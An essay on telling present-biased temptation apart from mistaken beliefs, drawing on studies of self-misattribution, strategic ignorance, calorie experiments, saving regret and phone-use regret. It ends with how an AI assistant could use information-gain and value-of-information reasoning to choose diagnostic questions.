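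People can remember an experience accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022) give the example of someone who tries a restaurant while hungry and overestimates how good it is. Similarly, Ana could go to the gym during an exhausting month, decide that exercise is always exhausting, and still believe it after the month ends. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong also argue that expectations can distort what people learn, because how much people enjoy something depends partly on how it compares with what they expected.

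People may even know the relevant facts and not apply them to themselves. In *Asymmetric Naïveté*, Fedyk (2016) asked 57 accounting students when they and their classmates would submit the topic for a project. On average, students expected to submit their own topic 22 days before the deadline and their classmates to submit theirs 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days. If the students had only underestimated the work involved, they should have been equally optimistic about their classmates. They must have been wrong about something they thought was special about themselves, such as their willpower or how much free time they would have.

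Fedyk found a similar difference in a laboratory experiment where participants chose how many rounds of tedious work to do. They chose about 3.3 fewer rounds when the work was immediate than when they chose in advance. They predicted a drop of about 1.4 rounds for other people and almost none for themselves. Telling such people how others behave may have little effect, because they already have a fair idea of it and think they are different.

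### When a tempted person blames circumstances

The most serious difficulty for tests based on information or experience is that a tempted person may explain their behaviour by a false belief about their circumstances. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, model a person who underestimates their own present bias and never revises that opinion. They remember what they did but not the circumstances at the time. When they act in a way they did not expect, they attribute it to their circumstances. A smoker who keeps smoking more than planned might decide that smoking helps them concentrate, and a student who goes to too many parties might decide that parties are more fun than they are.

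The same logic can apply to Ana, whose numbers here are invented. She estimates the effort of each visit by averaging how hard the day feels and how hard she believes Fridays usually are. When that belief is correct, her estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 16. The later benefit is 10 and her beta is 0.7, so she goes when the estimate is below 7. Because she is naive, she thinks she goes whenever it is below 10.

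| | Range of effort she believes in | Fridays she expects to go | Fridays she goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0 to 16 | 63% | 44% |
| After long experience | 6 to 22 | 25% | 25% |

At first she goes less often than she expects and concludes that Fridays must be harder than she thought. This belief makes each visit look harder, so she goes even less, which seems to confirm it. She stops revising the belief when it fully explains her behaviour. By then she thinks Fridays are 6 units harder than they are. Since the belief has half the weight in her estimates, it makes each visit look 3 units harder, and she goes only when her estimate without it would have been below 4.

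Ana is now worse off than when she started, although she predicts her own attendance perfectly. She also sincerely believes that going to the gym takes more effort than it does. If a friend convinced her of the true effort, she would go more often, as would someone whose only problem was a mistaken belief. But she would go on only 44 percent of Fridays, although going would be worthwhile on 63 percent. Her response to the facts would show that she had been mistaken, but not that the mistake was the original or only cause of her low attendance.

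This matters for the slider experiment because Breig and colleagues told students what they had done, but not how busy their evenings had been. The three students below each planned five tasks for Monday and did four.

| | What she concludes from the feedback | Plans next Monday | Does next Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Monday evenings bring demands of 4 (true) | 4 | 4 |
| Tempted, and realises it | Her beta is 0.75 (true) | 5 | 4 |
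| Tempted, but blames Mondays | Monday evenings bring demands of 4 (they bring 2) | 4 | 4 |

The first and third students respond identically, so the experiment would classify both as mistaken. Breig and colleagues checked whether feedback changed how busy students expected to be. Expected busyness rose among those classified as mistaken, though the rise could have been due to chance. A tempted student who blamed her Mondays would also say she expected to be busier.

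The third student could also conclude that all her evenings are busy, not just Mondays. Suppose she comes to expect demands of 4⅓ every evening, when the true figure is 2. She plans five tasks for Monday and now does (0.75 × 14⅓ − 2) ÷ 1.75 = 5. Her overestimate of Wednesday's demands exactly offsets her temptation to put work off. Heidhues and colleagues prove a similar result for a fully naive person who divides work between two periods and faces unpredictable demands in each. Such a person can end up behaving as though they had no present bias, despite having both that bias and a false belief. In other versions of the model, the person overcorrects and does too much work early.

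### Signs that the lesson was the wrong one

Heidhues and colleagues use their theory to reinterpret the payday results. Economists usually treat people who predict their own behaviour correctly as aware of their present bias. By that standard, inexperienced borrowers had a beta of 0.73 but believed it was 0.92, while for experienced borrowers both figures were 0.86. If borrowers had learned the truth about themselves, their perceived beta should have fallen to about 0.73. If they had learned to blame circumstances, their perceived beta should have stayed at 0.92 and their measured beta should have risen to 0.92, because this method wrongly equates accurate prediction with self-knowledge. The observed 0.86 is slightly closer to the second prediction. However, the experienced borrowers were different people from the inexperienced ones and may have been less tempted to begin with.

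Changing the incentives gives a more direct test. Someone who blames circumstances may predict accurately while nothing changes, but still expects to give more weight to the future than they will, so they should overestimate how strongly they will respond to a new reward for behaving well. As Heidhues and colleagues point out, even experienced payday borrowers, who predicted their borrowing accurately without the $100 offer, overestimated how much the offer would reduce it.

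The theory also predicts that the original error will return in a new setting. A person who has failed at one diet may decide that diet caused unusual cravings, and start the next one as confident as before. Someone who had learned about their own temptation would be more cautious about every diet. The evidence is mixed. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's participants learned just as much when the second date involved a new task, which suggests they had learned something about themselves. But both tasks were tedious, and participants did both online within a few weeks, so they could equally have concluded that they were busy that month or disliked this kind of work.

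To find out whether a person has blamed the wrong thing, an observer needs a record of the circumstances that does not depend on the person's explanation. If the third student had noted each Monday evening what else she had to do, she could have seen that the demands were 2, not 4. She would then have had to explain in some other way why she put off the task.

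## Seeking and avoiding information

A student who blames her busy Mondays could check whether they really are busy. People can often test a belief like this before acting on it, and whether they check is another clue to why they act as they do.

Economists start from a simple benchmark. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, explain that in standard theory information is valuable only if it leads to better decisions, and that a person can always ignore it at no cost. Free information about a decision therefore never has negative value for a consistent person who maximises expected utility, unless ignorance gives them an advantage over somebody else:

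average value of the best choice once the facts are known ≥ value of the best choice without them

Suppose Ana has no present bias and thinks on Monday that Friday's effort is equally likely to be 8 or 11. The average is 9.5, so she plans to go and expects to gain 0.5. If she could find out first, she would go only if the effort was 8, gaining 2 half the time, or 1 on average. Finding out is therefore worth 0.5 to her, and she should do it if it takes less trouble than that.

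The more confident Ana is that the effort is 8, the less checking is worth to her. If she thinks there is only a 2 percent chance that it is 11, checking is worth 0.02, and mistaken Ana, who is certain that it is 8, sees no point in checking. Nordström, Thunström and colleagues (2020) likewise point out in *Strategic ignorance of health risk* that a standard decision-maker turns down free information only if she expects it not to change what she does. So a confident false belief may fully explain why someone doesn't check.

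### Staying ignorant to keep to a plan

The benchmark no longer holds if the person is tempted and knows it. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models someone with time-inconsistent preferences who can learn for free how much a good will harm them later, but may choose to stop learning.

Suppose a treat gives 1 unit of pleasure now and causes a later harm of 1.5 or 3.5 units, with equal probability, and the person's beta is 0.5.

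| | Does not know the harm | Learns that it is 1.5 | Learns that it is 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as it feels at the time | 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 |
| What she does | Abstains | Indulges | Abstains |
| Result with temptation removed | 0 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |

In advance, the tempted person would rather abstain in every case, because even the smaller harm exceeds the pleasure. Learning the harm leads her to indulge half the time, which leaves her worse off by 0.25 on average. A consistent person abstains whatever the harm is, so is no worse off for learning it. If the tempted person is aware of her temptation, she has a reason to refuse the information in advance, but if she is naive she has none, because she expects to abstain anyway.

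Now suppose the treat is on offer every day, with no known last day. If she learns today that the harm is 1.5, today's treat feels worth 0.25, but today she also counts each later day on which she gives in as a loss of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With two or more such days ahead, she would rather not know, even with the treat in front of her. Not looking today makes sense only if she trusts herself not to look tomorrow, because otherwise she might as well look today. Looking and not looking can therefore both be self-sustaining habits. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that, in their model, the outcomes with some deliberate ignorance are better than complete learning for all of the person's successive selves.

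A friend who knows the harm might help more by giving a warning than by revealing the exact level. Suppose the harm could also be 0.5, and all three levels are equally likely. If the friend says only whether the harm is above 1, the person expects a harm of 2.5 after a warning and abstains, and without a warning she rightly indulges. *Information Nudges and Self-Control* shows more generally that the best information for present-biased consumers is a recommendation to abstain whenever the risk is above some cutoff. But some people who would like a warning cannot get a credible one. If the harms above the cutoff were 1.5 and 2, the warned person would expect 1.75, which feels like 0.875, and she would indulge anyway.

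### Learning irrelevant facts first

A tempted person may also seek out facts she considers irrelevant. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment*, imagine a voter who wants to judge candidates only on their policies but knows scandals will sway her on election day. She could mute all news about scandals, but she cannot control what else she will come across before she votes, and she prepares for the worst.

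Suppose that approving a candidate with good policies is worth 1 to her and approving one with bad policies is worth −1. On the day, a clean record will add 2 to a candidate's appeal and a scandal will subtract 2. Half of all candidates have good policies, and half of each group have a scandal. If she has learned only about policies, the most damaging later news could make her reject two-thirds of the good candidates and approve two-thirds of the bad ones, for an average result of −1/6. If she has learned only about scandals, she will approve every clean candidate and reject the rest, whatever she hears later. Her average result is then 0, which is better than −1/6.

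Kitano and Yanagita's theory is about a very pessimistic voter, and they do not test it on real voters. Still, it implies that an observer should not assume people who read up on irrelevant facts are just curious or confused about what matters.

### Experiments on refusing free information

Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Woolley and Risen that comes close to Carrillo and Mariotti's idea. Museum visitors could accept a free bet on a student's grade that paid up to $25, and could first find out how much it would pay. When the bet paid only if the student did badly, 57.8 percent chose not to know the amount, apparently so that a large sum would not tempt them into a bet they found distasteful. But 42.9 percent also chose not to know when the bet paid only if the student did well, so most of the people who avoided the information probably had some other reason.

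They also review an experiment by Huck, Szech and Wenner in which participants did tedious work for either €1 or €0.10 a task. About 32 percent of those who could learn their rate beforehand chose not to. These participants worked as hard as people who knew they had the high rate, and harder than people who knew they had the low one. Many said they wanted to avoid being discouraged by a low rate or pressured by a high one. Not knowing the rate seems to have kept them working, though some presumably worked hard for €0.10 a task when they would have preferred to stop.

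People also refuse information that would help them resist temptation. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* (Thunström, Nordström and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 148 adults in Stockholm chose between a chicken dish and a beef dish for lunch. They knew that one had 900 calories and the other 490, but not which was which. The researchers then told 55 people the answer. The other 93 chose between two folded sheets, one with the answer and one blank, and 54 (58 percent) took the blank one. Those who now knew which dish had more calories could reconsider their choice, and the researchers weighed the leftovers.

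Among people who had first chosen the chicken, which was the 900-calorie dish, the results were as follows.

| | People | Average calories eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers told them | 36 | 558 |
| Could choose whether to know | 56 | 676 |
| – chose to know | 27 | 546 |
| – chose not to know | 29 | 798 |

The gap between 798 and 558 calories exaggerates the effect of ignorance, since people who care little about calories are probably more likely to take the blank sheet and would eat more anyway. Comparing 676 with 558 is fairer because the 676 figure includes everyone who had the choice. This comparison suggests that being able to avoid the information added 118 calories to the average lunch.

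Thunström and colleagues explain this by guilt. In their model, a present-biased person feels guilty about eating more than she thinks she should, but less guilty if she doesn't know the harm. Suppose a dish gives 1 unit of pleasure and has a later harm of 0 or 1.5, with equal probability. Beta is again 0.5, and knowingly eating the harmful dish causes 0.5 units of guilt. If the diner checks the harm, she eats the harmless dish but refuses the harmful one, because 1 − 0.75 − 0.5 is negative. Checking therefore gives her 0.5 on average. If she doesn't check and feels no guilt, she eats the dish and expects 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, so at the table she would rather not know. Without temptation, she would check, because checking would give her 0.5 and not checking only 0.25.

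The person in Carrillo and Mariotti's model uses ignorance to resist temptation, whereas this diner uses it as an excuse to indulge. But the direct evidence that the Stockholm diners were tempted is weak. The researchers estimated each person's present bias from hypothetical choices about money, and found that it predicted ignorance only when they excluded five people with extreme answers.

### Other reasons for not looking

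Nordström and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 201 adults in Copenhagen, and 46 percent of those who had the choice declined to learn the calories in their meal. Neither present bias nor scores on a self-control questionnaire reliably predicted who declined. The researchers instead favour the explanation that people stay ignorant so they can believe something pleasant. Those who declined estimated their meal at 550 calories on average, compared with 650 among people who were never offered the information.

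The decliners may also have held the lower estimate before they turned down the information. Someone already fairly sure of having picked the lighter meal had little reason to open the envelope. Nordström and colleagues argue that the decliners were not simply indifferent, because they ate 501 calories on average, while the ten people who received the information but said they would have declined it ate only 301. Even if a difference based on so small a group is real, it shows that the information would have changed what the decliners ate, not that they expected it to. Someone confident in a false belief would wrongly expect the information to change nothing.

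Golman and colleagues report that, in a study of hypothetical choices by Woolley and Risen, participants who thought calorie counts would put them off dessert were more likely to ask for a menu without them. These people can't have declined the information because they thought it would make no difference.

Some people avoid bad news because they don't want to hear it, even when no temptation is involved. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff (also reviewed by Golman and colleagues), 5 percent of participants gave up $10 to avoid the result of a test for one herpes virus, and 16 percent did so for a type they considered more serious. Investors likewise log in to their accounts less when the market has fallen. Diners may also want to avoid calorie counts. In *Welfare effects of nudges*, Thunström (2019) found that calorie labels on a menu can act as an "emotional tax" on some people, and Nordström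 and colleagues report that people with low self-control around food reacted more negatively.

Others just put off the effort of looking. If finding out about Friday takes 0.4 units of effort today and is worth 0.5 later, someone with a beta of 0.7 values that benefit at only 0.35 today and puts off looking until tomorrow. This person is tempted to avoid a small chore, and may end up honestly mistaken about Fridays. Golman and colleagues therefore count a refusal as active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would refuse it even if it were free. Many apparent cases may not meet these conditions. In one survey, 18 percent of people at high risk of HIV who had taken a test never returned for the result, but only 23 percent of those said they were afraid of it.

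### Wanting to know at one time and not another

A single refusal fits all these explanations, so an observer learns more by offering the same fact twice, once well in advance and once just before the choice. For a treat or dish that is on offer only once, the earlier examples give these values for knowing the harm:

| | Treat with a harm of 1.5 or 3.5, no guilt | Dish with a harm of 0 or 1.5, with guilt |
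|---|---|---|
| Tempted and aware, deciding in advance | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Tempted and aware, deciding at the moment of choice | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| No temptation, at either time | 0 | 0.25 |

In both examples, only the tempted person changes her mind about whether she wants to know. The second column is more useful in practice because even a naive person, who doesn't foresee her temptation, wants the facts about the dish in advance and avoids them at the table. A request for commitment, by contrast, depends on people foreseeing their temptation.

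I know of no experiment that has offered the same people the same facts at both times. Golman and colleagues suggest that hungry diners and smokers with a craving may prefer not to know the risks, but they argue only that this is plausible. The Copenhagen experiment provides a hint of this. Only 19 percent of the people who received the calorie information said they would have declined it, while 46 percent of those with a real choice did decline. But people may simply be reluctant to admit that they would rather not know.

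Wanting the facts early and avoiding them late still does not prove temptation. Bad news may be more unpleasant when it is about the meal in front of you, and a person who has already looked need not look again. The observer should therefore use facts that are new each time, such as the calorie counts of that day's dishes, and make looking and not looking equally easy. The observer should also ask beforehand what the person would do if the count were high. Someone who says she would order something else, but then declines to see the count, is not relying on a confident belief that the dish is light.

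Offering the fact again once the choice is final also helps show why a person refused it. Someone who refused only to keep to her plan no longer has a reason to refuse, but someone who dreads bad news or guilt still does.

For Ana, the fact could be a record of how hard her recent Friday visits were. If she has talked herself into believing on Friday that going will take 11, a record showing 8 would undermine her excuse, so she may ask for it on Monday and decline to open it on Friday. Mistaken Ana doesn't have this reason to avoid it, because a record showing 11 would confirm that she is right to stay home.

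## Regret and other judgements made afterwards

Suppose Ana stayed at home on Friday instead of going to the gym, and when a friend asks her afterwards, she says she wishes she had gone. She may have known that the visit was worth making and stayed on the sofa anyway. She may have believed a false warning about her knee and learned the truth later. Or she may have waited in for a parcel that was 90 percent likely to come but never did. People call all of these regret, but the first comes from temptation, the second from a mistaken belief and the third from bad luck.

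Ana's bad luck with a parcel doesn't show whether she was tempted or mistaken. If she had the odds right, waiting in was sensible and would be sensible again next week, even though anyone who makes ten such decisions should expect to regret one of them.

Psychologists distinguish process regret, which concerns how a person decided, from outcome regret, which concerns the result. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) use this distinction in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* to interpret regret about phone use. The distinction helps rule out bad luck as an explanation, but giving in to temptation and acting on a careless belief can both cause process regret.

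### Comparing regret with what the person said earlier

The best way to tell which kind of regret Ana has is to compare it with what she said before and during the choice. In each case below, she planned on Monday to go, expecting an effort of 8, and then stayed home.

| | On Friday, as she stays at home | On Saturday | Once she has the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted, judgement unchanged | Thinks it takes 8 and that she ought to go | Wishes she had gone | Still wishes she had gone |
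| Tempted, judgement shifted | Thinks it takes 11 | Wishes she had gone | Still wishes she had gone |
| Misled on Thursday | Thinks it takes 11 | Is glad she stayed | Wishes she had gone |
| Mistaken, corrected by Friday | Knows it takes 11 | Is glad she stayed | Is still glad she stayed |

If Ana expects on Friday to be sorry and stays at home anyway, she is probably tempted. If she becomes sorry only when she learns that the warning was false, she was probably mistaken. A shift in her judgement is harder to recognise, because she changes her mind on Saturday without having learned anything new. Mistaken Ana doesn't regret skipping the visit. At most she regrets having planned it, for instance if she paid for a class in advance.

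A naive person can also foresee regret on Friday, because by then she only has to judge the choice in front of her. But she may say she won't be sorry because she will go tomorrow instead, so the friend should ask about that too. The question also has to exclude bad luck, since someone waiting for a parcel could truthfully say she may regret not going. A better question is, "If everything turns out as you expect, will you still wish you had gone?"

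The friend should write the answers down at the time, because people misremember what they used to think. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) reports that when students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

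Hindsight bias can make a mistake look like temptation. If Ana stayed at home because she believed a false warning about her knee, then once she learns that the knee is sound, she may remember having doubted the warning all along and report that she stayed at home despite knowing the knee was sound. Hindsight bias can also make bad luck look like a mistake, if she decides that she should have known the parcel wouldn't come.

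### People who wish they had saved more

The largest studies of regret in this area rely on memory. In *Saving Regret*, Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues (2018) asked 1,590 Americans aged 60 to 79 how they would spend and save if they could go back to about age 45. Almost 64 percent said they would have saved more. The researchers then asked these people what they would have spent less on and let them withdraw their first answer if they could not have cut anything, which reduced the share to 58.5 percent.

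Respondents had already rated themselves on 12 traits, several related to procrastination, and reported surprises that made their finances better or worse than expected.

| Financial surprises reported | Share who wished they had saved more |
|---|---|
| Only bad ones | 73% |
| Both good and bad | 61% |
| None | 55% |
| Only good ones | 36% |

After allowing for income, health and other differences, a bad surprise raised the probability of regret by 13 to 15 percentage points, and a good one lowered it by 11 to 13. The 12 traits alone explained only 1.6 percent of the variation in regret, while the surprises explained about 7 percent. The journal version, *Saving regret and procrastination* (2023), reports that people with traits linked to procrastination regretted their saving about as often as people without those traits.

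Many of these people may still have been tempted to spend too much. If people judge their saving by how things turned out, their regret will depend on luck, whatever caused them to save as they did. Suppose three people each earn 100 in the first half of their careers. In the second half, each has a one-in-five chance of earning only 40 and otherwise earns 100 again. They cannot borrow, savings earn no interest, and well-being in each half is the logarithm of spending, so an extra unit of spending matters less to someone who already spends a lot.

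| | Saves in the first half |
|---|---|
| Knows the odds and has no present bias | 10.6 |
| Knows the odds and has a beta of 0.7 | 0 |
| Thinks that income cannot fall and has no present bias | 0 |

If their income falls, all three will wish they had saved 30, because they could then have spent 70 in each half. If it doesn't fall, none of them will wish they had saved more. In a survey of many such people, shocks would explain all of the regret, even if every low saver had been tempted.

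In real life, people also need to save for a retirement they know is coming, so a tempted saver should often have regrets even without a shock. The weak link between procrastination and regret is therefore some evidence against temptation as the main cause. But the self-ratings were crude. 77 percent of respondents said they "sometimes" put off things they should do, which hardly distinguishes one person from another. Over half the people who reported no surprises still had regrets, and everything the researchers measured explained only about 13 percent of the variation.

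Breig and colleagues cite the survey among evidence that beliefs matter for choices over time, but people can suffer a financial shock without having held a false belief. For example, someone may lose a job after estimating the risk correctly. Börsch-Supan and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate people who underestimated a risk from those who were unlucky or faced greater risks than anyone could have foreseen.

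Answers to their questions about Social Security, the American public pension, are better evidence of mistaken belief. Among recipients aged 65 and over, 32 percent said they received less than they had expected and only 10 percent said they received more. Luck alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. About two-thirds of those who received less wished they had saved more, compared with about half of those who received what they expected. But people were still reporting their past expectations from memory.

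Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan (2026), in *Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the U.S. and Singapore*, again found that regret was related mainly to shocks and only weakly, if at all, to procrastination. Fewer people had regrets in Singapore than in the U.S., which the researchers attribute to fewer adverse shocks. They also think Singapore's compulsory saving softens the effects of shocks. But compulsory saving would also protect people from the temptation to spend, so the lower level of regret does not show whether it helped with shocks or with temptation.

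### Regret after using a phone

Phone studies can measure regret within minutes or hours of a choice and check some of what people say against logs. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people for a week. An app recorded their social media use, and after a session they reported how much they regretted it and whether they had spent more time than they intended.

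Across 1,445 sessions, regret correlated at 0.48 with the reported gap between intended and actual time, but at only 0.20 with the logged length of the session. When the researchers considered both together, the gap was still a much stronger predictor. This suggests that people mind breaking a plan more than they mind spending a long time on social media. However, participants reported their intention only after the session, together with their regret. Someone who felt bad about a session might have remembered intending a shorter one, and the log can't be used to check this because it recorded only the time spent.

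In interviews, participants described two ways of losing time. One said, "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it." Another opened her phone to relax before sleep and found that "suddenly two hours has passed by". The first account sounds like temptation. The second involves a false belief about how much time had passed, though temptation may have made her less inclined to check the clock. Some participants also said they felt regret from the start when they used social media to avoid a task. That would be good evidence of temptation if they had reported it then, but they reported it in interviews after the study.

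Guo and colleagues recorded people's intentions before asking about regret. For a week, their software asked 17 people why they were opening an app and then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants reviewed the screenshots and rated their regret from 1 to 7. The researchers used a language model to classify what people did on social media.

| Intention on opening the app | What they did | Sessions | Average regret |
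|---|---|---|---|
| To communicate | Only communicated | 46 | 2.87 |
| To communicate | Also did other things | 90 | 3.02 |
| To browse social media | Any activity | 181 | 3.95 |

Departing from the intention to communicate made little difference to regret, while intending to browse made a much larger one. This seems to conflict with the finding that regret depends on breaking a plan, but Ahmed and colleagues asked about time, whereas Guo and colleagues counted even a brief look at something else as a departure.

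People who regretted browsing they had intended to do may already have been tempted when they opened the app, or they may have expected the feed to be more interesting than it was. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people how much they want to browse that day and how much they expect to enjoy it, both in the morning and as they open the app. Neither study did this.

### Whether the later judgement is any better

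Even an accurately reported regret is only the person's opinion at one later moment. Kivetz and Keinan (2006) argue in *Repenting Hyperopia* that this opinion changes predictably with time, as guilt about indulgence fades and the feeling of having missed out on pleasure grows.

In a working-paper version, Keinan and Kivetz report an experiment with 63 airport travellers and park visitors. They asked each person to recall a choice between work and pleasure, made either in the past week or at least five years earlier, and to rate their regret from 1 to 7.

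| | Chose in the past week | Chose at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Regret about choosing pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Regret about choosing work | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Each group had only about 16 people, and the study did not track anyone's regret over time. People also picked their own examples. A decision to work that someone still remembers after five years may have meant missing a wedding, whereas last week's may have meant missing a film.

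A second study avoided part of this problem by asking 69 students about their winter break. Those who thought about the break that had ended a week earlier mostly wished they had worked, studied or saved more, while those who thought about the previous year's break mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves, travelled or spent more. The wish to have indulged more was even stronger among 24 alumni at their 40-year reunion. But people who attend a reunion may have had successful careers, and so may find it easy to think they could have studied less.

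So Ana may regret an evening of pleasure if her friend asks about it a day later, but be glad of it in five years. How far ahead people imagine their regret can also affect new choices. In *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz report that shoppers who thought about what they would regret in the distant future bought more pleasurable products and fewer practical necessities. An adviser who chooses how far ahead a person should look may therefore influence what that person decides.

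The later judgement can also be biased against rest. On Saturday, the effort of a Friday visit would be over, but its benefit would still lie ahead. If mistaken Ana gives the past effort only half its weight, going seems to have been worth 10 − 0.5 × 11 = 4.5, so she regrets staying at home even though it was the right choice.

One reply is that a later judgement deserves more trust when it agrees with an earlier plan. Suppose a visit is equally likely to be worth making or not, and Monday's and Saturday's judgements are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 percent of the time and both are wrong 4 percent of the time, so they are right in 94 percent of the cases where they agree. If Saturday's judgement merely repeats Monday's errors, the figure stays at 80 percent.

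The two judgements must also rest on the same facts. Mistaken Ana wanted on Monday to go because she expected an effort of 8, and on Saturday she wishes she had gone because she discounts an effort of 11, so her judgements agree even though both are wrong. The friend should ask her on Monday whether she would want to go if the effort were 11, and on Saturday whether she would want to go next Friday if the effort were 11. Both questions place the effort and the benefit in the future. Mistaken Ana should answer no to both, while tempted Ana, asked about her true effort of 8, should answer yes to both.

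Some errors could remain even then. If Ana is rested on both Monday and Saturday, she may underestimate on both days how unpleasant exercise is when she is tired. On Friday she may know something that she forgets on the other two days, just as the runner in Bryan and colleagues' example may know best how much running hurts.

### Regretting the same thing again and again

Repeated regret makes bad luck a less likely explanation. If each parcel has an independent one-in-ten chance of not arriving, the chance that Ana will wait in vain on five particular Fridays is one in 100,000. Regret that recurs every week therefore probably comes from how she decides.

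When people keep doing what they want to avoid, the cause isn't necessarily temptation. One participant in Ahmed and colleagues' study wanted not to lose control of her time to technology, but said she did every morning. She may have known each time what would happen, or believed each time that she would look for only a minute. People can hold on to a false belief for years if they get poor feedback or blame the wrong thing.

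Expressing regret also requires no sacrifice. Someone may say every night that they regret watching television, because they think they ought to, yet be unwilling to watch any less. Börsch-Supan and colleagues made a modest check on this by asking a follow-up question about spending cuts, and about 8 percent of those with regrets withdrew them. A stricter check would be to ask what a person would give up to act differently next time.

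Repeated regret is most informative when the person knows the facts before acting again. Suppose Ana has seen that her visits take an effort of 8. If she says on Friday that she will be sorry to miss this one, and then stays at home for the sixth week running, a mistaken belief about the effort no longer explains her choice well.

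## How an assistant could ask and intervene to find out

The friend who questions Ana on Monday, Friday and Saturday has to keep careful notes and turn up at the right moments. An AI assistant that already manages Ana's diary could do this more easily. It could ask her questions before and after each visit, store her answers and show her how hard she found earlier visits. But Ana will not put up with many questions, so the assistant should start with those most likely to distinguish between the causes.

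### Choosing the next question

Statisticians rate a question by its expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For possibilities with probabilities p,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and three equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give two equivalent formulas for the gain:

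gain = entropy of the causes now − average entropy of the causes after the answer

gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if the cause were known

Under the second formula, a good question is one whose answer the assistant cannot predict now but could predict if it knew the cause. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game of 20 Questions about a famous man. Asking whether he is European gains 0.80 bits, because the candidates are evenly split and the answer for each is clear. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.01 bits, because a player could not predict the answer even after learning who he was.

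Suppose the assistant thinks Ana is equally likely to have a false belief about Friday's effort, to be tempted and naive, or to be tempted and aware. On Monday it can tell her how hard her Friday visits have been and see whether she changes her plan. It knows the effort but not what the visit is worth to her, so it cannot work out her reaction for itself. Alternatively, it can offer her a commitment at a small price. These probabilities are invented for illustration:

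| | False belief | Tempted and naive | Tempted and aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes her plan on learning the true effort | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accepts the paid commitment | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Ana has a one-in-three chance of changing her plan, so the entropy of her response is 0.918 bits. If the assistant knew the cause, the entropy would be 0.722 bits for a false belief and 0.469 for either kind of temptation, an average of 0.553. Stating the effort therefore gains 0.918 − 0.553 = 0.365 bits. The same calculation for the commitment gives 0.837 − 0.636 = 0.20 bits.

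By Bayes' rule, the assistant's beliefs after each response are as follows.

| What Ana does | False belief | Tempted and naive | Tempted and aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes her plan on learning the effort | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Keeps her plan | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Accepts the commitment, if offered first | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Refuses it, if offered first | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Keeps her plan, then accepts the commitment | 3% | 14% | 83% |
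| Keeps her plan, then refuses it | 13% | 60% | 27% |

Neither probe is enough alone, because stating the effort doesn't separate the two kinds of temptation and the offer doesn't separate a false belief from naive temptation. If the responses are independent once the cause is known, the two probes together gain 0.54 bits in either order, but stating the effort first is still better. If Ana then changes her plan, the offer would add only 0.09 bits and the assistant can leave it out. If she keeps her plan, the offer gains 0.21 bits, slightly more than it would have at the start. She will also know by then how hard the visit is, so she can judge what the commitment is worth.

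The calculation covers only the explanations on the assistant's list, which here leaves out bad luck and people who are both tempted and mistaken. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to be overconfident about a few hypotheses, so their method asks the model for a varied list and discards any that conflict with earlier answers. An assistant that listed only different kinds of weak will would choose questions that distinguish between them, and might never discover that Ana was mistaken.

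### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, argue that an assistant should ask a question only if the answer is likely to improve its help enough to outweigh the burden on the user. Choosing questions by information gain can favor ones that are informative but not useful, because information gain measures neither the improvement nor the burden.

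Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to recommend a forfeit large enough to make Ana go whatever happens. Suppose also that she would follow the recommendation. If Ana is tempted, she would gain 2, but if she is mistaken, she would lose 1 when the effort is 11 and 6 when it is 16. The table shows Ana's average benefit when the assistant recommends the forfeit only if it expects the forfeit to help her.

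| | Mistaken Ana would lose 1 | Mistaken Ana would lose 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Without asking anything | 1.00 | 0 |
| After stating the effort | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| After offering the paid commitment | 1.00 | 0.27 |

In the first column, the offer gains 0.20 bits of information but does Ana no good, because the assistant would recommend the forfeit whether she accepted or refused. Stating the effort is worth 0.13, so it is not worthwhile if it causes her more trouble than that. In the second column, a wrong diagnosis is harmful, so the assistant should recommend nothing until it knows more, and both probes become valuable.

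Some kinds of help make the diagnosis less important.

| | Effect on tempted Ana | Effect on mistaken Ana (effort of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| A forfeit that makes her go in any case | +2 | −1 |
| The same forfeit, cancelled if the effort is above 10 | +2 | 0 |
| A gym on her way home, which saves 2 units of effort | +4 | +1 |

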